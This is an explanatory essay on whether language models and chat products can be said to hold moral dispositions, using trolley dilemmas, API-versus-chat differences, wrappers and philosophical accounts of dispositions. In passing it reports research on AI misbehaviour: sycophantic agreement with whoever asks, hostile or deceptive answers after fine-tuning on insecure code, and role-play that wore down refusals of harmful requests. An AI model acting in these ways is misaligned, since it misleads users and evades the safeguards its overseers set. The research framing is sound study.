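# Ethical Dispositions of Language Models and of the Products Built on Them

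## Models, chat products and sacrificial dilemmas

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat products (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) on their models. They also sell access to the models through an API, a programming interface that developers and most researchers use to send questions. Researchers have tested these systems on many of the standard dilemmas of moral philosophy, and they usually report the results as facts about a model, such as that it leans utilitarian or refuses to sacrifice anyone. In doing so, they attribute a disposition to the model, meaning a stable tendency to answer in a certain way across a stated range of conditions. But the answers the public reads come from a model together with everything the product adds around it, and the same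 question can get different answers through the API and in the chat product.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical moral questions through the API and the chat product. They took 100 stories from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had sided with the teller in each story, and each story had a counterpart told from the other side, in which the teller was at fault. A model that clears the teller in both versions is agreeing with whoever asks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this in 72.6% of the pairs through the API and 44.2% through the chat product. Companies do not generally disclose which checkpoint (saved version of a model) produces a given chat reply, so some of that gap may come from the model rather than the product. The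 effect also appears outside quarrels and with another company's models, since *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a large difference between chat and API for ChatGPT-4o and a smaller one for ChatGPT-5.

### From the question to the reply

Suppose somebody asks a chat product: "A runaway streetcar is about to kill five workers. You can pull a switch and send it onto another track, where it will kill one. Should you pull the switch?"

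The oldest layer under the reply is the base model, which the developer trains on a very large body of text to continue a text. This training sets the weights, the numbers that turn an input into probabilities for the next piece of text. A base model that receives the streetcar question may answer it, but it may just as well continue with four multiple-choice options or the next exam question, because such text often follows questions of this kind. Only the developer controls this stage. Outsiders can study it where a company publishes its base weights, but the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish them for the models behind those products.

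Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer further adjusts the weights, typically with examples of good replies (fine-tuning) and then with reinforcement learning, which makes a reply more probable if people or an automatic grader score it highly. The model learns to answer questions at this stage, and it also acquires much of its readiness to refuse. If graders give high scores to replies that lay out both sides of a dilemma without choosing one, such replies become more common. The developer mostly controls post-training, although some companies let business customers fine-tune a copy of a model for their own use. Outsiders rarely see the examples or the grading rules.

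*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) groups fine-tuning with system prompts because both change how a model processes its input. The two need to be separated when attributing a moral verdict. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects remain when the weights are used in another product, while a system prompt does not carry over. The system prompt and all the remaining stages are part of the wrapper, which is everything in a product that shapes answers without changing the weights.

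The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running the product places before the user's message. The model receives both as one input, so a line such as "do not take sides on contested moral questions" can make a "yes" less probable without changing the model's weights. OpenAI writes the system prompt for ChatGPT, and a business that builds its own app on the API writes its own. A researcher who sends only the question through the API usually has no system prompt. Outsiders seldom have the current text of a product's system prompt, so Wang and colleagues worked with publicly circulating copies, which they treated as possibly incomplete or out of date.

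The instructions a business customer adds can determine a model's verdict. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one with deontological principles and one with utilitarian principles. In a validation study, each reliably answered in line with its principles. *Caught in the Cascade*, by Neumann and Singh, describes how OpenAI's "chain of command" resolves conflicts between instructions: OpenAI's platform-wide rules override the business customer's instructions, which override the user's. A user who demands a plain yes or no may therefore not get one. It is hard to guess from outside which way added instructions will change a model's behavior. In a pilot for *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o refused an essay-writing task almost always through the API and very rarely on the website. The researchers called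 the difference "mysterious" and suspected that the website's system prompt caused it.

Conversation history and memory are part of the same input. The product sends earlier turns back to the model with each new message, and it may add the user's standing preferences and notes from past chats. If a user praises Kant for half an hour and then asks about the streetcar, the model receives all of that text with the question. The user can open a fresh chat or switch memory off, but generally cannot see what the product has retrieved or how it has worded it. An API request carries only the history that the developer includes. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which deals with health questions, gives system instructions and memories as reasons why GPT-5.3 may answer the same question differently in the chat product and through the API.

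The product also selects which model answers, a step called routing. A menu may offer the user a "fast" and a "thinking" version, and the company can also send different subscription tiers, accounts or test groups to different variants without telling anyone. API customers name the model they want. Some names include a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, while others, such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, don't specify a fixed version. Wang and colleagues rotated their questions across several accounts and found no significant effect of the account, but the company could still have been running hidden tests.

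The model then returns probabilities, and sampling turns them into words. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. At a temperature of 1, the software draws in those proportions, so ten users asking the same question would get a mix of answers. With the temperature close to zero, it picks the more likely piece nearly every time, and all ten would get "Yes". Another setting, top-p, drops the least probable pieces before the draw. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, a further setting limits the length of that reasoning. The company fixes these values in its chat product and does not display them, but API customers can set many of them.

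Separate filtering software may check the question before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user, and may block either. The company that runs the product controls these filters, and the model's developer often has its own as well. A user who reads "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether it came from a filter or the model.

The API does not quite give researchers the model with all of this stripped away. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) sent the same trolley prompt to one version of GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. He thinks a change in OpenAI's safety filters, or in other software around the weights, is a plausible cause. The API returns a code that identifies the serving set-up behind each answer, which might have helped to identify the cause, but he had not recorded it.

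Neumann and Singh stress that each party to such a system typically sees only the part it manages. In an app built on somebody else's API, the small firm knows its own prompt but not the model company's filters, and the user knows neither. Neumann and Singh add that an odd result may come from a combination of parts rather than from any single one. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave clear advice on one trolley case in December 2022 and later stopped advising for or against the sacrifice. New weights, a new system prompt or a filter could explain the change, so an observer can infer little from the changed answer alone.

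### The switch and the footbridge

The streetcar question is the switch version of the trolley problem. Philippa Foot described the first trolley case in 1967, with the driver making the choice. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander at a switch and added a second case, the footbridge version. In it, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a large stranger. You can save the five people only by pushing him onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley but he will die. Both versions are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others.

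According to classical utilitarianism, we should always act to produce the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. On this view, five deaths are worse than one, so you ought to pull the switch and, other things being equal, you ought to push. A utilitarian can still resist pushing by doubting that a body would stop a trolley, or by worrying that a habit of pushing would damage public trust. Rule utilitarians judge acts by the rules that would do the most good if people widely followed them, and those rules may well forbid the push.

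Deontological theories hold that some kinds of act are wrong even when they would lead to a better result, typically because they break a duty or violate a right. These theories disagree about the switch. An absolute ban on killing innocent people rules out both sacrifices. The doctrine of double effect allows a harm that you foresee but do not intend, if the good at stake is large enough, but forbids using the harm as your means. It therefore permits pulling the switch, since the rescue would work just as well with nobody on the side track, but forbids pushing the stranger, because the rescue depends on the stranger's body.

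A "yes" to the switch therefore does little to separate utilitarians from deontologists, and the wording of the question can make this harder. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which adapts psychological tests for language models, pairs Thomson's text about the driver with the question of whether turning the trolley is "morally permissible". Many deontologists would say yes, and so would utilitarians, who think it is required. The prompt that Himmelreich replicated uses the question "Should I pull the lever?", which has no obvious one-word answer for a deontologist who thinks the act is allowed but optional. Researchers who study models nonetheless call an answer utilitarian if it endorses the sacrifice and deontological if it rejects it, without implying that either theory lies behind the answer.

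Most people accept the sacrifice in the switch case and reject it in the footbridge case. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, discuss two features that drive this pattern. One is whether the harm is a means or a side-effect. Most respondents would let a doctor divide the last dose of a drug among five patients in the early stages of a disease, though a sixth patient, who needs the whole dose, will die. Most object to the doctor taking that patient's organs to save the five. The other feature is personal force. People are more willing to accept a harm when the agent only sets a mechanism going than when the agent inflicts it directly. The footbridge and switch cases differ in both features, so comparing them cannot show which feature explains the difference in people's judgments.

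The best-known explanation, the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, holds that the thought of harming someone at close quarters triggers a fast aversion, which favours rejecting the sacrifice, while slower reasoning about outcomes favours accepting it. The switch hardly triggers the aversion, so reasoning about outcomes prevails. Later research found that emotion also contributes to utilitarian judgments and deliberation to deontological ones, so Ludwig and colleagues treat the links between emotion and deontological judgment, and between deliberation and utilitarian judgment, as tendencies only.

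A machine may reject the push in the footbridge case because of how the question is worded. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) put the case to Delphi, an early AI system for moral judgments, which replied "It's not ok". The paper suggests that the wording might be responsible, since "push him" sounds more violent than "pull the switch".

### What a "yes" measures

The philosopher Guy Kahane has spent much of the last decade arguing that accepting both sacrifices is not enough to make somebody a utilitarian. He points out in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that the core of utilitarianism is the impartial maximization of everyone's good, and that its rejection of ordinary moral rules follows from that aim. Egoists reject the same rules but care about nobody else's good. Somebody who would push the stranger has set aside one rule in one unusual situation, and may still favour friends over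 strangers or think lying is always wrong.

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether people who endorse sacrificing one person to save several also show the impartial concern for others that utilitarianism requires. Their first study gave 194 Americans four dilemmas involving direct physical harm, including the footbridge dilemma. Those who endorsed more sacrifices scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire (a correlation of 0.29) and were more lenient about offences such as padding an expense account (0.25). The second study, with 283 participants, measured impartial concern. People who endorsed more sacrifices said they would give slightly less of an imaginary $100 bonus to a charity for the developing world (−0.12), and they identified no more than others with humanity as a whole.

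These are small correlations from online samples, and a correlation of 0.29 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between people. They do not show that the typical person who would push is callous. More tellingly, the researchers found no link between answering "yes" and generosity to distant strangers, even after controlling for psychopathy. Such a link would be expected if a "yes" expressed impartial concern.

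*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) developed this criticism into a positive account with two dimensions. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm or even kill innocent people when that brings about a better outcome. Impartial beneficence is giving equal weight to everyone's well-being, including one's own and one's family's, which in practice can mean giving away much of one's income or donating a kidney to a stranger. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire developed for the purpose, measures the two separately. They were independent among ordinary people, and those with more empathic concern tended to endorse impartial beneficence more and instrumental harm less. Moral philosophers who endorsed one tended to endorse the other, presumably because a philosopher who accepts utilitarianism accepts both. Trolley cases concern only instrumental harm,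 and Kahane and colleagues note that philosophers originally introduced them to explore questions within deontology.

Another worry is that the usual measure, the proportion of sacrifices a person accepts, treats utilitarian and deontological leanings as opposite ends of one line. A high score can come from strong concern for the five or from weak reluctance to harm the one. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, separated these with process dissociation, a method from memory research. They compared responses to dilemmas where the two inclinations conflict and dilemmas where they agree.

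In one of their incongruent dilemmas, a driver can avoid a mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman. Concern for outcomes favours swerving and reluctance to harm opposes it. In the congruent twin the driver would swerve into a group of children, and both inclinations oppose it. Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes decides the response, and D the probability that, when it does not, reluctance to harm does. If neither decides, the person accepts the harm. Then:

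P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and D follows:

U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Two people who each reject half of the incongruent sacrifices get the same score on the usual measure. Suppose the first rejects 90% of the congruent harms, which gives U = 0.4 and D = 0.83, and the second rejects only 60%, which gives U = 0.1 and D = 0.56. The second person accepts as many sacrifices as the first but cares much less about the number of lives saved. Someone who accepts every harm in both sets has a U and D of zero, but would score as a perfect utilitarian on the usual measure.

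U and D do seem to measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people another task to do at the same time lowered U without changing D, while inducing empathy raised D without changing U. In the experiments of Ludwig and colleagues, making the harm a means, or making it personal, raised D and lowered U, but these separate effects were not visible in the proportion of sacrifices people accepted. Lyu and colleagues used a battery of 20 dilemmas to measure the people who talked to their two chatbots. Participants who discussed the dilemmas with the deontological chatbot had a higher D afterward and no significant change in U, while those who talked to the utilitarian one had a higher U and no significant change in D. It is less certain what D consists of, since it may reflect explicit thinking about moral rules as well as a felt aversion.

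Kahane's critics also used process dissociation to reply to him. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) combined it with the judgments of philosophers to argue, as their title puts it, that *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. Philosophers who call themselves consequentialists endorse sacrificial harm more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists do. But a contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that reports this finding calls it a non sequitur to conclude that other people who endorse the sacrifice share the philosophers' reasons. Kahane and colleagues accept process dissociation as an advance but deny that it answers them. They argue that preferring five lives to one in an emergency involves no self-sacrifice and no choice between strangers and family, so even a high U is little evidence of impartiality. They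 seem to be right on that narrower point. U measures concern for the number of lives saved better than a count of "yes" answers does, but it doesn't measure impartial beneficence.

The correlations with psychopathy were found in humans, and there is no reason to expect them in language models. The logical point doesn't depend on psychology, though, and Himmelreich repeats it for models, arguing that the label may overstate what a "yes" measures. Models can also answer "yes" in ways that few people would. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, still answered "Yes" to the trolley problem when a version of Himmelreich's prompt reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". Researchers have also begun to test models with the finer instruments. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) used the Oxford scale and a questionnaire called CNI, which estimates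 sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. CNI includes the preference for inaction because accepting the sacrifice in an ordinary trolley case always means acting, so a respondent who merely tends to leave things alone will look like a deontologist.

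## What it means to say that a model has a moral disposition

Whichever questionnaire a researcher uses, the result is a set of answers that one set of weights produced inside one wrapper. Getting from those answers to "GPT-4o leans utilitarian" takes a further step, and it helps to write down first what the researcher has measured:

P(answer | dilemma, weights, wrapper)

A model's moral disposition is the probability that it gives a particular answer, given the dilemma, the model's weights and the wrapper around them. The dilemma includes its exact wording, because "Should I pull the lever?" and "Is it permissible to pull the lever?" are different inputs. A single reply is one sample, so estimating the probability takes many replies.

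Suppose a model endorses the sacrifice in 95 of 100 API requests, all with the same wording and no system prompt. That estimates one such probability. "Model X is utilitarian about the switch case" claims much more, namely that the probability would stay high if the wording or the wrapper changed. In full, the claim would read:

P(utilitarian answer | d, weights of X, w) ≥ t, for every wording d in D and every wrapper w in W

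Here D is a set of wordings, W is a set of wrappers and t is a threshold, say 90%. Readers can't check the short claim because it leaves out D and W. The claim may be true of GPT-4o if W contains only the bare API, but it is false if W also contains the deontological chatbot that Lyu and colleagues built on GPT-4o.

An average over wrappers would be a weaker claim, but it hides differences between them. A model that always answers "yes" in half of the wrappers and never in the other half averages 50%, the same as a model that answers "yes" half the time in every wrapper. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, accept that their tests of AI agents measure whole configurations. Changing the temperature alone moved one of their rates by up to 48 percentage points. They think that averaging over a representative set of configurations could in principle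 measure a property of the model, but they do not attempt it, and someone would first have to decide which products are representative.

A product's answers depend even on whether it uses one draw or many. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar asks whether a model is inconsistent if its single answers vary but converge on a clear result over many samples, or whether the combined result is its true answer. In the notation above, returning one draw and combining many are two wrappers around the same weights. If "yes" has a probability of 60%, a product that returns one draw says "yes" 60% of the time, while a product that takes the majority of 101 draws says it about 98% of the time. Both figures are correct, so researchers have to state which one they are reporting.

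Routing adds a complication, because the wrapper then also picks the weights. What the user gets is a mixture, summed over the models to which the product may send the question:

P(answer | dilemma, product) = Σ P(weights | dilemma, wrapper) × P(answer | dilemma, weights, wrapper)

A product might send 70% of trolley questions to a fast model that answers "yes" 90% of the time, and the rest to a reasoning model that answers "yes" 20% of the time. Its users would then get "yes" 69% of the time, although neither model has that tendency.

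### The Inference Attribution Problem

An outsider who sees only the answers may be unable to work backward to the weights at all. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, calls this the Inference Attribution Problem. He writes the probabilities behind a deployed system's answers as a function of eight things:

P_deployed = F(θ_base, D_SFT, R_pref, x_sys, G_RAG, A_activation, I_logit, S_sampler)

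The first three items on the list are the base model's parameters, the effects of fine-tuning on examples, and the effects of training on people's preferences. Together they determine the post-trained weights. The other five belong to the wrapper and are hidden system instructions, retrieved documents, interventions on the model's internal activity while it runs, adjustments to the scores of possible next words, and the sampling settings. The list omits routing and separate filters, which would also belong to the wrapper. An auditor usually sees only samples from P_deployed.

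Camargo proves that such samples cannot, in general, identify their source. For a given input, let P(w) be the probability that the model gives to each possible next word w, and let Q be any other set of probabilities that is zero wherever P is zero. The software can turn P into Q by adding log(Q(w)/P(w)) to the score of each word. Because scores are exponentiated to produce probabilities, adding this term multiplies each P(w) by Q(w)/P(w), which gives Q(w).

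Suppose a model's weights give "Yes" a probability of 30% and "No" 70%, and a company wants 90% and 10%. It adds log 3 to the score for "Yes" and log(1/7) to the score for "No". The probabilities become 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1. An outsider would see the same distribution of answers from an unadjusted model whose weights gave "Yes" 90%. Camargo groups systems that share an output distribution into an equivalence class. An auditor can learn from a system's answers which class it belongs to, but not which member of the class it is.

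Wang and colleagues detected a difference between the API and the chat product, but their scores alone are not enough to identify its source.

The proof describes a worst case, though, and covers only one input at a time. To imitate another model on every dilemma, the adjustment would need the right ratio for every input, so it would amount to a second model. Most wrappers are probably cruder, and crude wrappers leave traces. Temperature, for instance, can't change which of two one-word answers is more likely, so it can't alone explain why the API mostly returns "Yes" and the chat product mostly "No". Camargo acknowledges that open weights, published policies or access to the model's probabilities would considerably reduce the problem. He also says that his paper is conceptual and does not show that any major company secretly steers its products in this way.

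Camargo draws a practical distinction between model audits and system audits. A model audit covers the behavior that a model encodes or that people can elicit from it. A system audit covers the deployed service, with every runtime policy in place. The same checkpoint can behave differently across regions, subscription tiers and dates, and two different checkpoints can look alike once a company has configured them. He therefore gives the runtime policy a time index, and argues that "Model X exhibited bias B" may be underspecified without a date and a configuration. A business that wants to build its own app needs the model audit, while a regulator worried about the moral advice the public receives needs the system audit.

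### What has the disposition

The formula mentions the weights, but that does not settle what has the disposition. Philosophers have been debating the related question of what a user talks to in a chat. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity that belongs to a single conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls this entity a thread and holds that it continues even if the product switches models halfway through.

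Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, take a different view of the switch between models. They conclude that such a conversation involves two successive minds, if it involves any, because the second model cannot use the first model's stored internal state and has to process the transcript again with its own weights. In one case they cite, Claude completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" becomes active before the second line begins and steers the line toward that ending. If another model took over mid-line, it would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might end the line differently.

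A system can have a moral disposition without having a mind. In Chalmers's terms, a system has a quasi-belief if its behavior can be interpreted as believing something. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes him as calling quasi-beliefs "cheap", in that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. A tendency to answer "yes" requires even less. The thread lasts for one conversation, but "Claude rejects the push" is a claim about many, so the attribution needs something that recurs across conversations. There are four plausible candidates.

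Much of the moral understanding in post-trained models seems to come from the base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, report that internal features found in base models typically carry over to the post-trained ones, which suggests that post-training mostly selects from what is already there. But it is hard to say what a base model's own moral views would be. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the base model, together with the sampling software, as a simulator that can produce many characters and has no preferences of its own. On their account, users who trick a chatbot into making threats have not uncovered its real nature, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". A base model would continue a lecture on Kant and a pamphlet by Bentham with opposing moral views.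 *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that "large language models can" means only that somebody has found an entity, based on the model, that can. By the same reasoning, "the base model is utilitarian" would mean only that somebody had found a prompt that brings out a utilitarian.

Lazar reports a test that supports this. He and two coauthors took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, varying some feature so that each version was more worth choosing than the last. Each model then chose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose better versions more often. GLM 4.5 Base, a base model, scored 10% for coherence, while the best models in the study scored between 70% and 80%.

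The post-trained weights are the obvious candidate for what people mean by "GPT-4o". A company can use them in several products, and a researcher can hold them constant while changing everything else, so they are the natural explanation for whatever stays the same. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) objects to speaking of a bare model's beliefs, since the model is a function that does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system. Chalmers rejects the model as the user's interlocutor, partly because it is abstract and does not change during a conversation. Neither point counts against attributing dispositions to the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object's actual behavior never seems to be necessary for its dispositions. A glass, for example, can be fragile without ever breaking. The basis of a stable tendency should also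 stay the same during a conversation.

Chalmers's remaining objection, which is more serious, is that the same weights behave so differently across contexts that no single description of beliefs and desires fits them all. If a user tells the model to play a villain, the same weights produce both the villain's moral judgments and the assistant's. Anyone who attributes a moral disposition to the weights therefore has to specify the wrappers for which it holds.

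The assistant character may remove some of that variation. Marks and colleagues distinguish the model, the overall AI system and "the Assistant", a character whose lines the model writes. They think attributing values to the model is risky, but that it is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as a reader does to a character in a novel. Lazar similarly describes the base model as a kind of "superposition" of billions of possible personas, and the character as the one that post-training makes dominant and stable.

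The way training generalizes supports this picture. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half the questions in an unrelated evaluation, while a control model trained on secure code gave none. Marks and colleagues explain that somebody who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the whole character in that direction. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad shift disappears, because a helpful person might then write it too.

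*R²A* (2026), a paper on fitting personas to tasks, splits a model's output into the selection of a persona and the realization of that persona in text. The same split, written as a sum over possible characters z, fits the formula here:

P(answer | dilemma, weights, wrapper) = Σ P(z | dilemma, weights, wrapper) × P(answer | dilemma, weights, wrapper, z)

The equation holds for any way of sorting answers into characters, so it explains something only if researchers can identify the character without looking at the verdict. Some evidence suggests they can. In a study that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each. The activity varied mainly along a line from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. In one conversation with repeated questions about the model's own experience,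 the activity drifted away from the teacher end, and the model began to describe itself as conscious. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind and altered only the stored activity from the model's earlier replies. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten answers without the edit and a "language model" in all ten with it. They describe these results as preliminary.

The idea of a character is least helpful when the same assistant gives different verdicts on the same case. GPT-4o's answers to the switch case vary greatly with the wording, and it would be odd to say that each rephrasing produces a new character. Lazar also suspects that post-training stabilizes the persona only near the material it covers. In his coherence test, the models did better on statements close to their alignment training than on more remote ones. He suggests that on unfamiliar questions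 a model may revert to the disorder of the base model, though he has not yet tested this. If he is right, the assistant could lack a settled character when it answers an exotic trolley case.

The last candidate is the whole product. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that a response never comes from a language model alone, and that interfaces, instructions and human interventions also organize a conversation. The product is the right thing to examine to find out whether ChatGPT advises its users to push the stranger, even if a filter alone determines the answer. But a company can replace the model inside a product and keep the product's name. An auditor's findings about the old version may then predict nothing about the new one, and they won't carry over to another firm's app built on the same weights either.

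For most claims in the research literature, the post-trained weights seem the best thing to attribute a disposition to, provided that the wrappers are specified. The character is a hypothesis about why those weights behave consistently over some range of contexts. Beckmann and Butlin note that the distinction between weights and character could disappear if post-training ever made every other persona unreachable, because each model would then have exactly one character.

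### Masks and finks

An antidote can stop arsenic from killing someone without making the arsenic any less poisonous. Philosophers say that the antidote masks the arsenic's disposition. Masks are counterexamples to a simple and once popular analysis, on which a thing has a disposition if and only if it would give the response when the trigger occurs. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, the other main source of counterexamples is finks, where the trigger itself changes whether the thing has the disposition. If a sorcerer would harden a fragile glass the moment anything struck it, for example, the glass is fragile now but would not break if struck.

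A filter that blocks a reply is clearly a mask. The weights still make "yes" likely, and the "yes" would appear if somebody switched the filter off. A system prompt that forbids verdicts is harder to classify because it changes the input, so one could equally say that the trigger never occurred. Routing resembles a fink because the trolley question itself causes the product to replace the model that would have said "yes". A character can be finkish too, if questions about the model's inner life cause the model to shift away from the assistant character whose views the user wanted to hear.

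Lewis writes in *Finkish Dispositions* that he and a certain disc are disposed so that he would have a sensation of yellow if they came together. We can ascribe this disposition to him, to the disc or to the system they form, and in simple cases it doesn't matter which. It may matter when there is a fink, something that would add or remove a disposition when it is tested. A product that sends every moral question to a cautious model is disposed to refuse, while the model it bypasses is disposed to say "yes". These statements are consistent, but a study that reports only one of them as "the AI's view" will mislead its readers.

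Lewis also repaired the simple analysis. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some property of its own, such as its microstructure, that would combine with a blow to break it if the glass kept that property for long enough. This deals with the sorcerer, who takes the property away. Weights suit the repaired analysis unusually well because they stay constant while the model runs and anyone with a copy can put them into a different wrapper. The analysis does not deal with masks, because the arsenic keeps its chemical structure and still fails to kill.

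Refusals that come from the weights themselves are harder to interpret, because philosophers disagree about whether something internal to an object can mask its dispositions. If it can, a model may have a utilitarian disposition that its refusal training hides. Otherwise, the model lacks that disposition wherever it refuses. Himmelreich holds that a refusal is not evidence of a model's latent moral stance, which fits better with the first view.

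This idea is easy to abuse, because any awkward result could be attributed to a mask. Anyone who says that refusals mask a utilitarian disposition should state in advance what would remove the mask and which answer the model would then give. In the switch case, rewording the question removed the mask for GPT-4o, which went from refusing to almost always answering "yes". In the footbridge case, the same changes never produced a "yes", so there is no reason to suppose that one was masked.

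### Three readings of the same answers

On the latent reading, a model has an underlying tendency that each prompt reveals imperfectly. A simple version would be:

log-odds of "yes" = u + a(wording) + b(wrapper)

Here u is the model's tendency on a given kind of dilemma, and the other two terms are the effects of the wording and the wrapper. Himmelreich designed his prompts as several imperfect attempts to elicit u, but he stresses that its existence is a hypothesis. He also describes an eliminativist reading, on which there is no u and models construct an answer in each context. He says his data are not enough to tell which reading is correct.

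A third option is to report a profile, which lists the probability of each answer under each condition, without making claims about what produces the answers. Libert and colleagues' concept of a policy, a mapping from situations to distributions of verdicts, fits this approach. Any system that makes decisions has a policy, but they call it coherent only if, among other things, the verdicts stay the same when irrelevant wording changes and move consistently in one direction when the stakes rise.

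These readings make different predictions about wordings that nobody has tried. If the latent reading is right, a researcher who has estimated u from ten wordings should be able to predict a model's answer to an eleventh, and models that rank high on one wording should rank high on others. The eliminativist expects these predictions to fail, and trivial edits to change the answers as much as changing the number of deaths does. A profile is the best description if the answers are stable within each condition but differ between conditions in ways that no single number captures, for example if a model reliably calls the push permissible but also reliably advises against it.

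Tests of models acting as agents are partly at odds with the latent reading. Libert and colleagues tested nine frontier models in three simulated jobs, one of which involved a chemical leak and an instruction to wait for legal review. No model followed a coherent policy in all three jobs, rewording alone changed how often models made a given decision by up to 99 percentage points, and success in one job did not predict success in another. These results are strong evidence against a single moral tendency that shows up in every setting, but weaker evidence against narrower tendencies, such as one about sacrificial dilemmas. All three jobs also set a deployer's instructions against some other consideration, so part of the variation may reflect obedience rather than moral outlook.

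Evidence from inside the models could help more than collecting more of their answers. Beckmann and Butlin report that Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model "likes" a task. With the ordinary assistant, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for composing a phishing email. When the model takes on an evil persona, the same direction becomes active for phishing. This looks like a latent quantity whose value depends on the character. If researchers found a similar direction for sacrificial verdicts, and shifting it changed the answers under many unrelated wordings, that would strongly support the latent reading. Needing a separate intervention for every wording would support the eliminativist.

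For now the profile is the safest thing to publish, because it is true on either of the other readings. Its weakness is that the list of possible conditions is endless, and a bare list doesn't predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. A researcher who uses the profile to predict a neighboring case is already relying partly on the latent reading. The right reading may also vary with the dilemma. GPT-4o rejected the push under every rewording that Himmelreich tried, but its verdict on the switch changed under at least one.

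### Defaults that yield to instructions

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* argues that if one prompt can reverse a model's apparent beliefs, they are predictions that depend heavily on context, and describing them as beliefs is of little use. This is a natural objection to any claim that models have stable attitudes.

The objection conflates a model's default, meaning the answers it gives when its instructions favor no moral view, with its steerability, meaning how far those answers move when the instructions do favor one. Researchers can measure the two separately. Suppose model A says "yes" to the switch 95% of the time under each of fifty wordings, but 5% of the time when a system prompt tells it to reason as a strict Kantian. Model B's rate varies between 30% and 70% across the same wordings and also drops to 5% under the Kantian prompt. A is more steerable, because its rate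 falls by 90 points while B's falls by 25 to 65, yet A also has a much more stable default. Similarly, a vegetarian cook who grills a steak for a customer is still a vegetarian. The cook also has a second disposition, to cook what people ask for, which prevails in the restaurant.

Some instructed changes also seem shallow. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which playing historical figures left models' internal representations of what is true largely intact, while the broad misalignment that follows training on bad examples altered them more. In another study they cite, an assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model that the researchers had pushed much deeper into the role did not. So an assistant instructed to give a certain verdict may still have its default disposition, and a researcher can look for that disposition in what the model still refuses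 to do while playing a role.

Steerability becomes a problem if the model is too easy to steer. If half an hour of small talk about Kant changes the verdict as reliably as a direct order does, the default holds only near the start of a conversation, and few real conversations stay there for long. The empty system prompt of the bare API is also a wrapper. It is a convenient baseline, but it may be unrepresentative for claims about chat products.

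### Recognizing reasons and acting on them

So far, "answer" has meant a verdict in text. Lazar distinguishes two kinds of competence that are easy to confuse if we look only at such verdicts. Analytical normative competence is the ability to recognize and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical or behavioral competence is the disposition to take those actions. Someone can have one without the other, since a person may know what is right but be disinclined to do it, or be very bad at moral argument but reliably do the right thing.

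A trolley question in a chat window mostly tests moral analysis. Testing moral behavior would require estimating P(action | situation, weights, wrapper), where the wrapper includes tools that let the model act. The chemical leak scenario comes closer to this, since the model either enters the intervention code or waits. Lazar says that his own laboratory has worked mostly on analysis, and he doesn't assume that progress there will carry over to behavior. He notes that people who want to behave better don't usually see a doctorate in moral philosophy as the most direct way to do so.

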